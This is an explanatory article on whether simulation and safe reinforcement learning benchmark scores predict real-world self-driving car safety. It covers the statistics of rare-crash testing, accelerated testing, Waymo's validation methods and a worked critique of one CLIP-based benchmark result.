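| 0.07 | 0.4% |
| 0.45 | 17% |
| 0.90 | 69% |
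| 0.995 | 84% |

For the nearest vehicle at intersections, the measured reduction in the number of real drives needed was 82.9%. Luo and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 807 real drives without the simulations, instead of 138. A simulator with a correlation of 0.45 would have saved very few real drives.

These results are good evidence that a detailed reconstruction of a real drive can reproduce simple distances, but much weaker evidence that simulation predicts safety. The layout of each scene probably explains much of the agreement, since on an almost empty road the nearest vehicle is far away in both the real drive and the simulation. The data also cover only one policy, so they can't show whether the simulator would rank two policies correctly. Luo and colleagues didn't compare collisions, and they note that their method estimates only averages.

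The same method gave quite different results elsewhere. Luo and colleagues compared open-loop with closed-loop tests in nuPlan by whether the car came within a second of a collision, and found a correlation of only about 0.43 at intersections. They also compared 200 real and simulated tests of how well a four-legged robot kept to a commanded velocity after learning to walk by reinforcement learning in simulation, and found a correlation of 0.07.

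That low figure doesn't show that policies trained by reinforcement learning transfer badly, because the robot's real errors varied too little (their standard deviation was about 13% of the average) to give the simulator much to predict. When the researchers trained a small model to predict the real error from both the simulated error and the command, the correlation rose to 0.62. But the contrast with 0.995 shows that a result for one machine, simulator and measure may not hold for another.

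### Reinforcement learning on real vehicles

Several teams have trained a driving policy in simulation and then run it on a real vehicle without further training. In *MILER* (2026), a full-size vehicle drove round a test track with obstacles, hairpin bends and off-road sections at up to 33.6 km/h (21 mph). The policy had learned in a simulator that shows the surroundings as a simple labelled map. On the vehicle, a separate perception system turned camera and laser data into the same kind of map.

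The policy in *MILER* doesn't control the vehicle directly. *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which the policy drives a virtual car and the system keeps the real one aligned with it. This helps the real car handle differences in tyres or road friction that the simulator doesn't model. But a good result then depends on the policy, the perception system and the alignment method together, so the same policy might do badly with a different perception system.

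Other studies use different scales and measures. *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (2026) trained a policy with four simulated cars at one intersection and moved it directly to model cars 22 centimetres long. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), which studies how to transfer CARLA policies to real vehicles, reports "performance retention", a policy's result after the transfer steps as a percentage of its original result. The comparison appears to use routes in CARLA's simulated towns, so a high percentage would show that the transfer steps do little harm in simulation, not that the policy keeps its performance on the road.

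These demonstrations show that a policy trained by trial and error in simulation can drive a real vehicle, but not that a better simulated score leads to better real driving. Showing that would require testing several policies with different scores on real vehicles. When only one policy is tested and it completes a track safely, we can't tell whether a policy with a lower score would have done worse.

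It is also uncertain how far any of this applies to cars that carry the public. The models in Waymo's scaling study learned by imitating 5.6 million miles of driving by human safety drivers. But these were research models, and the study doesn't show how Waymo trains the software in its taxis.

A company might also use reinforcement learning for something other than its driving policy. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the ways to train simulated road users. So if a company says only that it "uses reinforcement learning", outsiders can't tell whether a comparison of safe RL methods applies to its cars. The company would also need to publish whether the driving policy itself learned this way, whether this was the main training or a later adjustment, and whether the training included a separate limit on harm.

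### The study nobody has published

No published study appears to compare driving policies' safe RL benchmark scores with their records on public roads. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving tests. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions or near misses. Nine concerned moving a driving policy from simulation to a vehicle, and five used reinforcement learning for this.

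Such a study would need to do the following:

1. Train at least 20 policies with a wide range of benchmark scores. With 20, a correlation of 0.45 would only just be distinguishable from zero.
2. Freeze each policy, so that the version on the road is the version that earned the score.
3. Install the policies in identical cars with the same sensors, maps and remote assistance, and assign them at random to the same routes and times of day.
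4. Record the same events per mile in both settings, such as contacts that the car initiates, hard braking and entries into closed lanes. Serious crashes would be too rare to compare across so many policies.
5. Decide how to compare the rankings before seeing the road results.

The first requirement conflicts with safety, since nobody should put a policy with a poor score on a public road. Leaving out low-scoring policies would narrow the range of scores and weaken the correlation, as it does for the eight methods above. Researchers could include these policies by testing on a closed track with dummy pedestrians and soft target vehicles. The result would then apply to staged situations rather than ordinary traffic, but it would still be much stronger evidence than a comparison of two simulators.

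A rank correlation alone would be a poor summary because it ignores how much the reversed policies differ in safety. Suppose three policies complete 95%, 94% and 70% of real drives safely. One simulator reverses the first two, and another reverses the last two. Both have a rank correlation of 0.5 with the road, but the second mistake is far more serious. *SimFoundry* (2026), a study of simulation for robots, uses a measure that accounts for the size of these differences. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference from any policy that the simulator wrongly ranked above or below it, then averages these differences across all policies. This gives (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.7 percentage points for the first simulator and (0 + 24 + 24) / 3 = 16 for the second.

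Lambertenghi and colleagues also recommend running the same test in simulation and in reality and publishing the results for all four combinations of pass and fail. The numbers below are invented.

| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 940 | 20 |
| Fails in simulation | 30 | 10 |

The simulated and real tests agree in 950 of 1,000 cases (95%), but the simulation misses 20 of the car's 30 real failures. A developer could catch more of them by setting a stricter pass mark in simulation, but this would also raise the number of false alarms above the present 30. The 95% figure would mislead a developer making that choice, because it comes almost entirely from easy cases that the car passes in both tests.

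## How much testing a claim about rare crashes needs

Even in a simulator that matched the road perfectly, researchers would need very many drives to show that serious crashes are rare. The benchmark tests described earlier use between ten and a few hundred episodes per policy.

### The rule of three

Suppose a policy has the same probability p of crashing in every episode, and the episodes are independent. The chance that it completes n episodes without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a crash-free test is the one that makes this chance 5%:

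> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

> p ≈ 3 / n

After n episodes without a crash, statisticians use the rule of three to set an upper limit of 3/n on the probability of a crash per episode. If the true probability were above 3/n, a crash-free run of n episodes would happen less than one time in 20. The true probability may be far lower than this limit.

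Tomilin and colleagues test each policy on 128 episodes. Their tasks don't involve driving, and their policies do incur penalties for unsafe behaviour. But if a driving policy completed 128 episodes without a crash, the 95% upper limit on its crash rate would be 3/128, or about 2.3% per episode. If each episode were one kilometre long, that would still allow about 37,000 crashes per million miles.

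The episodes also have to differ from one another. A policy that always takes the same action in the same situation will drive an identical scenario the same way each time, so repeating the scenario adds no evidence.

### Miles for a claim about serious injuries

The human benchmark in Waymo's published comparison is 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. To show a lower rate with 95% confidence, a car needs 3/0.21 = 14.3 million miles without such a crash. That distance equals about 23 million one-kilometre episodes.

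The 0.21 figure is an average over five areas, though, and San Francisco accounts for more than half of the expected crashes but less than a third of the miles. The figure also excludes freeways and unreported crashes.

| Outcome and area | Human rate per million miles | Miles without such a crash | One-kilometre episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury, all areas | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 1.3 million |
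| Airbag deployment, all areas | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 3 million |
| Serious injury or death, San Francisco | 0.39 | 7.7 million | 12 million |
| Serious injury or death, all areas | 0.21 | 14.3 million | 23 million |
| Serious injury or death, Phoenix | 0.10 | 30 million | 48 million |

Waymo considers even its present mileage too small for a separate comparison of fatal crashes.

These are minimum distances, because one crash during the test raises the required distance. The next table uses the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, and the human rate of 0.21.

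| Serious crashes during the test | 95% upper limit after n miles | Miles needed to show a rate below 0.21 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 14 million |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 23 million |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 30 million |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | 37 million |
| 12 | 19.4 / n | 93 million |

A safe car can easily fail the shortest test, which allows no serious crashes in 14.3 million miles. A car with half the human rate of serious crashes would average 1.5 over that distance, so it would have only a 22% chance of passing. Raising that chance to about 80% requires a test that covers about 93 million miles and allows up to 12 serious crashes.

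The evidence also applies to a particular version of the software. A fleet driving two million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace in autumn 2025, needs seven weeks to cover 14.3 million miles, and the company may release new software in that time. Waymo mostly pools its driverless miles, because dividing them by release would leave too few for a firm comparison. Its record is therefore strong evidence about the service over several years but weaker for the latest release.

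### A benchmark collision is not a serious injury

The 23 million episodes would be enough testing only if a simulated kilometre were as dangerous as an ordinary one and the simulator could identify serious injuries. The safe RL driving tasks meet neither condition. They count any contact as a collision, and most contacts on the road are minor. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, about 41% of the crashes that Waymo reports to NHTSA changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. A policy could therefore have many simulated collisions but few that would injure anyone.

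Running this many drives need not take long in a simple simulator. At 10 metres per second and ten steps per second of driving, a one-kilometre drive takes 1,000 steps, so 23 million drives take 23 billion. CRAX runs about a million steps per second on its faster tasks, and at that speed the whole test would take less than seven hours.

Testing complete planning software is much slower. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a test of the planner in Autoware, an open-source driving system, that ran about 6,000 episodes in 936 hours on several rented computers. At that pace, 23 million episodes would take about 400 years. More computers would shorten this, but simulators fast enough for a brute-force test generally leave out most of the car.

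### More random seeds don't solve the problem

Tomilin and colleagues measured how much it helps to average over more training runs, each with a different random seed (the number that fixes the run's random choices). The 95% confidence interval for the final score was about ±90% of the average with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and it narrowed little with more seeds.

That interval describes the average score of a training method, not the rate of a rare event in one policy. Suppose ten policies each complete 128 episodes without a crash. Pooling the 1,280 episodes gives an upper limit of 0.23% on the crash rate, but this limit applies to the average of the ten policies, and a car runs only one of them. If nine never crash and the tenth crashes in 1% of episodes, the tenth still has a 28% chance of completing its 128 episodes without a crash.

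The usual error bar doesn't help either, because it measures how much results vary between seeds. When all ten results are zero, the error bar has zero width, as if the crash rate were known exactly.

When unsafe events are common, researchers can overstate the precision of a result by treating every episode as independent evidence about a method. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* describes a MetaDrive test with ten training runs per method and 50 episodes per run. Adding scores from an image-and-text model to the training cut the share of episodes with more than four times the permitted cost from 31.6% to 19.4%. If all 500 episodes per method were independent, the 95% interval for this reduction would be about 7 to 18 percentage points. The published interval, which treats each training run as a unit, is 3 to 22 points.

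### Tail measures

The worst-tenth average used in the opening section is an example of conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average cost of the worst share α of episodes. A designer can put the limit on this figure instead of on the expected cost:

> average cost of the worst share α of episodes ≤ d

A simpler tail measure is the share of episodes whose cost exceeds a high threshold, which *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* calls the catastrophe rate. It doesn't reflect how far an episode exceeds the threshold, so the two measures can give conflicting results. In this example, episodes outside the stated share have no cost.

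| Policy | Average cost | Episodes costing more than 100 | Average of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of episodes cost 110 | 5.5 | 5% | 55 |
| 2% of episodes cost 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 200 |

Both policies meet an average limit of 25. The second has the lower catastrophe rate, but its worst tenth is almost four times as costly.

CVaR is useful when harm varies in degree, but it gives no information beyond the average cost when the cost is 1 for a serious crash and 0 otherwise. If such a crash has probability p, smaller than α, the CVaR at level α is p/α. At the 10% level that is ten times the average, so a limit on CVaR is equivalent to a limit on the average that is ten times as strict.

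Tail measures, which score a system on its worst episodes, do not reduce the amount of testing needed. In a test of 128 episodes, the worst tenth contains about 13 episodes and the worst hundredth contains one. If no serious crash occurs during the test, none of these measures will include one.

A car can score well on tail measures by staying almost still, just as it can on average cost. In the MetaDrive test above, 28.6% of the new method's episodes had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% of the standard method's. Some of the fall in catastrophes may therefore have come from cars that barely moved.

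### Making dangerous moments more common

Accelerated testing makes dangerous situations more frequent in simulation and then corrects for having done so. The correction, called importance sampling, gives each drive a weight:

> weight = probability of the drive in ordinary traffic / probability of the drive in the test
>
> crash rate = sum of the weights of drives that end in a crash / number of drives

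Suppose another vehicle cuts in sharply on one drive in 10,000, and the tested car crashes in 1% of those drives and in no others, so its true rate is one crash per million drives. A tester raises the frequency of cut-ins to one drive in two and runs 10,000 simulated drives. About 5,000 include a cut-in, and 50 end in a crash. Each crash is weighted by the true frequency of cut-ins divided by their frequency in the test, which is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is therefore 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or one crash per million drives, which matches the true rate. In ordinary simulated traffic, 50 crashes would take about 50 million drives.

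The estimated crash rate depends on the assumed frequency of cut-ins. If cut-ins really happen on one drive in 2,000, the true crash rate is five times the estimate, and the test would not reveal the error.

A single crash in a drive without a cut-in would raise the estimate from one per million to about 200 per million, because its weight is about 0.9999/0.5 = 2. A short test may look precise only because no such crash has happened yet. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* notes that importance sampling can become severely inefficient in complex scenarios because the estimates vary so much.

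Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, reduced this problem by changing only a few moves and leaving the rest of the traffic natural. The same group then used reinforcement learning to choose those moves. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), trained the traffic around the car rather than the car itself:

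1. They built simulated traffic from recordings of human driving.
2. At each moment, a formula identifies the nearby vehicle and the manoeuvre most likely to cause a crash.
3. A neural network sets the probability that this vehicle makes the dangerous move. All the other vehicles behave naturally.
4. Training rewards the network for making the final crash estimate less variable, not for causing as many crashes as possible.
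5. The training uses only moments in which a crash is a real possibility. In the highway simulations, it skipped more than 99% of time steps, which is why the researchers call the method "dense".
6. The test weights each crash to correct for the added danger.

The next table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence. In ordinary traffic, reaching that precision requires observing about 30 crashes.

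| Test | Ordinary traffic | Accelerated | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In the last two tests, a real Lincoln sedan running Autoware drove on an empty track while its software reacted to virtual vehicles, so nobody was at risk.

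For the two-lane highway, Feng and colleagues checked the method by comparing accelerated tests with ordinary ones. Crashes happened in 0.32% of accelerated episodes and in 0.000016% of 234 million ordinary episodes. After weighting, the crash rates, the mix of crash types and the distribution of impact speeds agreed. The ordinary episodes included only about 37 crashes, so this check could miss a moderate error.

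In this study, the finished test underestimated the crash rate when the researchers collected training data with the same policy they were training. They might not have noticed this without the long run in ordinary traffic.

At a rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, observing 30 of them would take 143 million miles of driving, or 230 million one-kilometre episodes. A 2,100-fold speed-up would cut this to about 110,000 episodes, which is practical even with fairly slow software.

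Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean that the accelerated test has the same expected result as their ordinary simulated traffic, so the method can't correct for anything missing from that traffic. They mainly varied road layouts and other vehicles' movements, and they list weather as a possible extension. A school bus with its stop arm out would need its own model and a realistic frequency in the simulation.

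No published study appears to compare one of these accelerated estimates with the road record of the same car. Two estimates for versions of Autoware suggest how much the results depend on the simulator. *TeraSim* gives 4,160 crashes per million miles for the planner, even with perfect information about its surroundings. The 25 million ordinary tests in the table imply about 1.2 crashes per million tests for the car on the highway track. If each test covered at least 400 metres, the shortest distance in the group's simulations, that is at most about 5 crashes per million miles, roughly 1/800 of the *TeraSim* rate. The software versions, roads and traffic all differed, so both figures could be right for their own conditions, but neither is a reliable forecast of the crash rate on public roads.

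*TeraSim* also puts the planner's crash rate at about 2,000 times the human rate. Its human figure, 1.86 per million miles, appears to count crashes rather than crashed vehicles, the mismatch described earlier. Using the human rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles instead gives a ratio of about 1,300.

### Replaying fatal crashes

Developers can also reduce the test miles they need by starting from crashes that have already happened. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with the Waymo system driving one of the vehicles. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver whose surprising action had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to react.

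The result for initiators comes partly from the method. For example, any car that obeyed the signal would avoid a crash caused by running a red light at high speed. The responder result is more informative, because the other driver still makes the mistake. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) cites a related result, in which a model of an attentive human driver prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk for responders in reconstructed fatal crashes. The two percentages measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which driver would do better.

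A reconstruction depends on the simulator's model of how each vehicle moved and what the car's sensors would have detected, and these simulations used synthetic sensor data. A more basic limit is that the list of Chandler crashes contains only the failures of human drivers. It omits failures of automated cars, such as shutting down because of a rounding error, or misclassifying a collision and dragging someone to the kerb.

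### Tests against an attentive driver

Waymo's collision avoidance tests cover many more situations. The standard is a computer model of a driver who is unimpaired and has their eyes on the conflict. Kusano and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. Engineers list possible conflicts from crash records, recordings of human driving, Waymo's own test drives and an analysis of the roads where the cars will operate.
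2. They stage many of the conflicts on a test track and record the sensor data. For those that are too dangerous or impractical to stage, they generate the data.
3. They run the car's software and the model driver through each scenario in simulation.
4. They count collisions and estimate the risk of serious injury. A collision between vehicles counts as a serious-injury event if that risk is at least 5%. The threshold is 1.5% for a child pedestrian and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.
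5. The software must do at least as well as the model on both counts in each of 35 groups of scenarios, and also for vehicles and for vulnerable road users overall.

The model reacts as quickly as attentive people did in recordings of real driving. It simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and only the best result counts, an advantage no real driver has. Waymo also requires the model to respond faster when the conflict involves a pedestrian or cyclist.

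Before Waymo began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, its software met the criteria across more than 13,000 scenarios. Kusano and colleagues don't report how many collisions either the software or the model had, so readers can't tell whether the software passed narrowly or easily.

For each launch, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with soft dummies and the same software. The simulation must produce at least as many collisions as the track. This requirement is sensible and conservative, but 70 is a small sample. Even if every result matched, the mismatch rate in similar scenarios could be as high as 4.3%, by the rule of three. The track tests also can't include hard impacts with other vehicles.

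Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions that followed a test driver's takeover and in which the car was the responder. The scenario list didn't cover 106 of them, or 25%. In 46 of those 106, another vehicle left a parking space or driveway in an unfamiliar way. Waymo added the missing scenarios, but it would need a fresh set of events to check how complete the new list was.

By design, the tests also exclude sensor failures, conflicts that the Waymo car starts, and later impacts from vehicles that weren't part of the original conflict. The collision count leaves out impacts to the rear of the car and any that occur while it is stationary, although the injury count includes them. Being hit from behind is the most common kind of crash for these cars on the road, so the collision count leaves out much of what appears in the public record.

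### Comparing the forecasts with the road

Kusano and colleagues don't try to forecast a crash rate. Their scenarios aren't weighted by how often each one happens, so passing 99% of them would not mean avoiding 99% of crashes.

Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* reports the company's first results without a driver in the car. The cars had 20 contacts, two of them serious enough for a federal database of tow-away crashes, and no reported injuries. Waymo presents this record as consistent with the reconstructions and the collision avoidance tests, but gives no earlier forecast to compare it with. By the rule of three, no injuries in a million miles gives an upper limit of three injury crashes per million miles. That is slightly below Waymo's present human benchmark of 3.77, which covers a different mix of cities. The absence of serious injuries was almost uninformative, since human drivers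 would have averaged only 0.21 serious-injury crashes over the same distance.

The simulations by Schwall and colleagues of test drives around Phoenix in 2019 are the closest thing to a numerical forecast. The 47 actual and simulated contacts described earlier amount to 7.6 per million miles, while the first million driverless miles had 20 contacts. The difference shows how far off a forecast can be when a company applies it to a new city without adjustment. It isn't a fair test of the simulations, because the driverless miles included the densest parts of San Francisco. Kusano and colleagues found between eight and nine times as many pedestrians in San Francisco and central Phoenix as in the Chandler area.

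The 2019 data better predicted the types of crashes that would occur. Schwall and colleagues found no cases of a car leaving the road or hitting a fixed object. Single-vehicle injury crashes have since been very rare in Waymo's driverless service, although one of its cars hit a utility pole in 2024.

Waymo says its road results help validate the process it uses to approve new software. That process includes simulated deployments, in which new software drives through large amounts of recorded traffic. The company doesn't appear to have published a crash rate predicted by these simulations alongside the rate later observed on the road.

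## A worked example: judging one published benchmark result

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, September 2026) reports a safety gain on a driving benchmark in enough detail for readers to test it. Tetteh and Fleming also wrote the comparison of average and worst-tenth costs described in the opening section.

### What the researchers did

Driving benchmarks usually add cost only once a collision has begun. Tetteh and Fleming wanted to know whether a picture of the scene could give an earlier warning. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description, and added it to PPO-Lagrangian, the basic multiplier method. Training works as follows:

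1. The policy drives using 259 numbers that describe the car and its surroundings. It never receives a picture.
2. On every fourth step, the program draws the scene from above. CLIP compares the drawing with four descriptions of good driving and four of bad driving, such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle".
3. The latest score for good driving adds a bonus of up to 0.1 to the reward on each step. A "confidence gate" shrinks the bonus when the good and bad scores are close together.
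4. The score for bad driving, averaged over each 20,000-step round of training, enters the update of the multiplier λ.

The finished policy drives without CLIP. The comparison is with PPO-Lagrangian alone, the standard method. The three MetaDrive settings differ in map size and traffic density, and each MetaDrive run had a million training steps and 50 test episodes. In the fourth task, from Bullet-Safety-Gym, a car must reach a goal in a room with hazards.

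| Setting | Runs per method | Catastrophes, standard method | Catastrophes, with CLIP | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +18.7 (+5.3 to +35.3) |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | +2.0 (−8.8 to +14.0) |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −12.2 (−21.8 to −3.2) |
| Bullet, car task | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −0.5 (−3.1 to +1.9) |

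A separate racing task, FormulaOne, served to examine how the method works. No CLIP score rose before collisions there.

Someone who saw only the Hard result might start from this claim:

> Adding CLIP to training makes a driving policy safer in dense traffic.

### What counted as a catastrophe?

A catastrophe is an episode with a cost above 100, four times the limit of 25. MetaDrive adds 1 to the cost for each step of contact or off-road driving, and in these tests the episode continues after a collision. Each step lasts a tenth of a second, so a catastrophe takes more than 10 seconds of contact or off-road driving. A single violent crash can stay well within the limit.

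The average cost on Hard fell from 149.8 to 105.1, which is still more than four times the limit. None of the 20 policies trained on Hard met the limit, so both sets of policies being compared are unsafe by the benchmark's own rule. The best policy had an average cost of 27.1.

> Adding CLIP to training makes long spells of contact or off-road driving rarer on MetaDrive Hard.

### Were the test scenarios new?

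The test scenarios came from the training pool, as Tetteh and Fleming state prominently. In June, they had reported in *Seeing Before Colliding* that a larger pool of 10,000 scenarios solved the seed problem described earlier. But the test seeds in that paper began at 10,000, and dividing them by 10,000 leaves remainders that start at 0, so the test scenarios were still in the pool.

The actual overlap may be small. Training ran for a million steps in episodes of at most 1,000 steps, so there were at least 1,000 episodes. If training drew scenarios at random, 1,000 episodes would include about 10% of the pool, or about five of the 50 test scenarios. Even 3,000 episodes would include about 13 of the test scenarios. Nobody can check the actual number, because the researchers did not record which scenarios each run used.

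A simple remedy is to use separate ranges of seeds for training and testing. *Environments*, a page of the MetaDrive simulator's documentation, shows how to do this. The 20 Hard policies would not need retraining. Testing all 20 on 50 new scenarios each would take at most a million steps, or about five hours at the speed of the original training runs.

> Adding CLIP to training makes long spells of contact or off-road driving rarer on MetaDrive Hard, on roads from the training pool.

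### How wide is the uncertainty?

The published interval for Hard excludes zero, and the rate fell for nine of the ten training seeds. A third of the total reduction comes from one seed, whose rate fell from 60% to 18%.

The researchers also trained a second set of five policies on Hard, intending to test a different confidence gate. The change never took effect, so these runs repeated the same CLIP settings. Their catastrophe rate was 27.6%, only 4 points below the standard method's.

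Four training seeds appear in both sets. For those seeds, the catastrophe rate was 30.5% with the standard method, 23% in the first CLIP set and 34.5% in the repeat. The same recipe with the same seeds therefore did better than the standard method in the first set and worse in the repeat.

Combining the two CLIP sets gives 15 runs with an average rate of 22.1%, 9.5 points below the standard method. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about −20 to +1 points for this difference, which just includes zero. Tetteh and Fleming describe the direction of the effect as detectable and its size as imprecise, but with the repeat included, even the direction is slightly doubtful.

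Testing several settings also makes a chance finding more likely. If CLIP had no effect in any of the four settings, at least one of four independent 95% intervals would still exclude zero about 19% of the time. Here two intervals exclude zero, in opposite directions. The increase on Easy comes from only three runs per method, but it is a good reason not to extend the Hard result to driving in general.

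> Adding CLIP to training probably makes long spells of contact or off-road driving rarer on MetaDrive Hard roads from the training pool. The reduction could be from almost nothing to 20 percentage points.

### Did the policy stay safe by making less progress?

Episodes with no cost and almost no reward probably account for part of the gap in catastrophe rates, as Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge. These episodes made up 28.6% of the total with CLIP and 5.2% without it. Leaving them out raises the catastrophe rate from 19.4% to 27.2% (19.4 / 0.714) with CLIP and from 31.6% to 33.3% (31.6 / 0.948) without it. The gap shrinks from 12.2 points to about 6.

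Staying still may be an especially good way to avoid cost in this simulator. In MetaDrive's default traffic mode, other vehicles don't move until the learning car comes near. If the tests used that mode, a car that barely moved would have met very little traffic.

The results don't include the distance driven or the share of the route completed in MetaDrive, but the reward gives a clue. MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* prints the default code, which replaces the reward with −5 on every step that adds cost. Adding those penalties back leaves mostly the reward for progress, at about one point per metre:

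> standard method: −653 + 5 × 149.8 = 96
>
> with CLIP: −468 + 5 × 105.1 = 57.5

By this estimate, the policies trained with CLIP made about 40% less progress while driving without a violation. Their cost per point of progress was slightly worse, at 1.83 (105.1 / 57.5) compared with 1.56 (149.8 / 96) for the standard method.

The estimate is rough, and it assumes that the tests kept the default penalties. The code also penalizes hitting a sidewalk, which doesn't necessarily add any cost. If the policies trained with CLIP hit sidewalks more often, that could explain some of the apparent difference in progress. Route completion would settle the question, and the simulator already calculates it at every step.

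Reward was a misleading measure of driving in the racing task. In June, the authors described their method as the only one that kept its cost within the limit on most runs while still earning a substantial reward. The September analysis shows that almost all of that reward was the CLIP bonus. Five policies that had averaged 31.8 in training earned 0.06 without the bonus. In 1,000 test episodes with six methods, no car completed the first of the track's seven stages.

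> Policies trained with CLIP probably have fewer long spells of contact or off-road driving per episode on MetaDrive Hard roads from the training pool. There is no good evidence that they have fewer per metre driven.

### Does the stated mechanism explain the gain?

The original idea was that CLIP would recognise danger before a collision and that training would respond earlier. Both predictions failed in the September paper's tests.

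For the first part, Tetteh and Fleming took steps from the racing task in which the car was touching nothing, and checked whether contact followed within a set number of steps, from 1 to 40 (1.6 seconds). They calculated the probability that a randomly chosen step followed by contact had a higher CLIP score than a randomly chosen step that was not. A score with no predictive value would give 0.5. All 96 results were between 0.149 and 0.497. Counting the steps since the start of the episode did better, at 0.512 to 0.614.

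A score that fell reliably before contact could also serve as a warning. But even when a falling score was counted as the warning, the confidence gate did not reach 0.60, the standard set in advance for the two longest periods.

For the second part, they examined the multiplier, λ. With typical values, the CLIP term tightened the cost limit of 25 by about 0.001. When they recalculated the training records without the term, λ changed by less than 0.0004 in every run. Better image scores wouldn't have helped much, because averaging over a whole round of training discards the timing of even a perfect warning.

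That leaves the bonus for good driving. On sampled videos from Hard, the confidence gate was almost fully open, with median values of 0.90 to 0.98. The average bonus was therefore about 0.06 per step, and it may have varied too little to guide the policy toward safer actions. The experiments didn't test the bonus separately, so its effect is unknown. Chance and reduced activity remain possible explanations.

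The authors deserve credit for publishing a result that changed their own conclusion. In June they had concluded that CLIP gives advance warning, and their best evidence from MetaDrive was a fall in catastrophes on Medium from 41% to 26%. That improvement disappeared with new policies and a stricter test procedure. They note that they didn't measure advance warning in MetaDrive, so the racing result doesn't rule it out there.

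On MetaDrive Hard roads from the training pool, a training recipe that includes a small CLIP bonus probably leads to fewer long spells of contact or off-road driving per episode, though nobody knows why.

### Which recorded road failures could the test have revealed?

Of the 14 road failures compared earlier with MetaDrive's safe-exploration task, only the Cruise left-turn recall and the Zoox side-approach recall clearly matched it. In both, the car misjudged another vehicle's path at a junction, a weakness that the Hard setting could plausibly reveal.

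The published figures can't show whether CLIP reduced it, because they count all kinds of contact together with departures from the road. MetaDrive's documentation suggests recording which kind of object caused each cost, which would allow a separate count.

The benchmark cannot test for most of the other failures, and adding the missing road users would not always fix that. For example, the documentation lists a cost of 1 for hitting a person, but the printed cost function has no line that applies it.

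The test is also far too small to measure rare crashes. Even if all 500 episodes had been free of catastrophes, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.6% on the catastrophe rate per episode. With CLIP, 97 of the 500 episodes had a catastrophe.

> In one simulator, a training recipe probably produced fewer very bad episodes than the standard method in the densest traffic tested. The reason is unknown.

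The result doesn't support any claim about a car on the road, and Tetteh and Fleming don't make one. It is still useful to a researcher deciding what to test next.

### The experiment that would help most

The most useful addition would be a control with a constant bonus. The researchers would train three groups of policies on Hard: one with the standard method, one with the CLIP bonus, and one with a fixed bonus of 0.06 per step that does not depend on the picture. They would test all three on scenarios outside the training pool and record route completion, distance and each type of collision.

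If the fixed bonus reduced catastrophes as much as CLIP did, the content of the pictures would not be the cause. If the reduction disappeared when catastrophes were counted per metre driven, the policies would mainly have driven less. If repeating the experiment showed no reduction at all, the original result would probably have been chance.

With 30 new runs per group, the 95% interval for the difference between two groups would be about ±6 percentage points, given the variation seen so far. Training would take roughly 460 GPU-hours, about a tenth of the time the researchers recorded for the whole study. A positive result would make the recipe worth testing in a more realistic simulator.

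### The checks for another paper

1. Find out exactly what adds cost and how much of it makes an episode unsafe. Check whether the policies met the benchmark's own limit.
2. Work out which scenarios the test seeds produce, and whether training could have used them.
3. Look for an interval based on training runs, not episodes. Look for repeat runs and for settings in which the method did worse.
4. Find the distance driven or the share of the route completed, and recalculate the result per metre.
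5. Check whether the researchers removed the supposed cause on its own, and whether the gain then disappeared.
6. Name a recorded road failure that the test could reveal, and check whether the results count that kind of failure separately.
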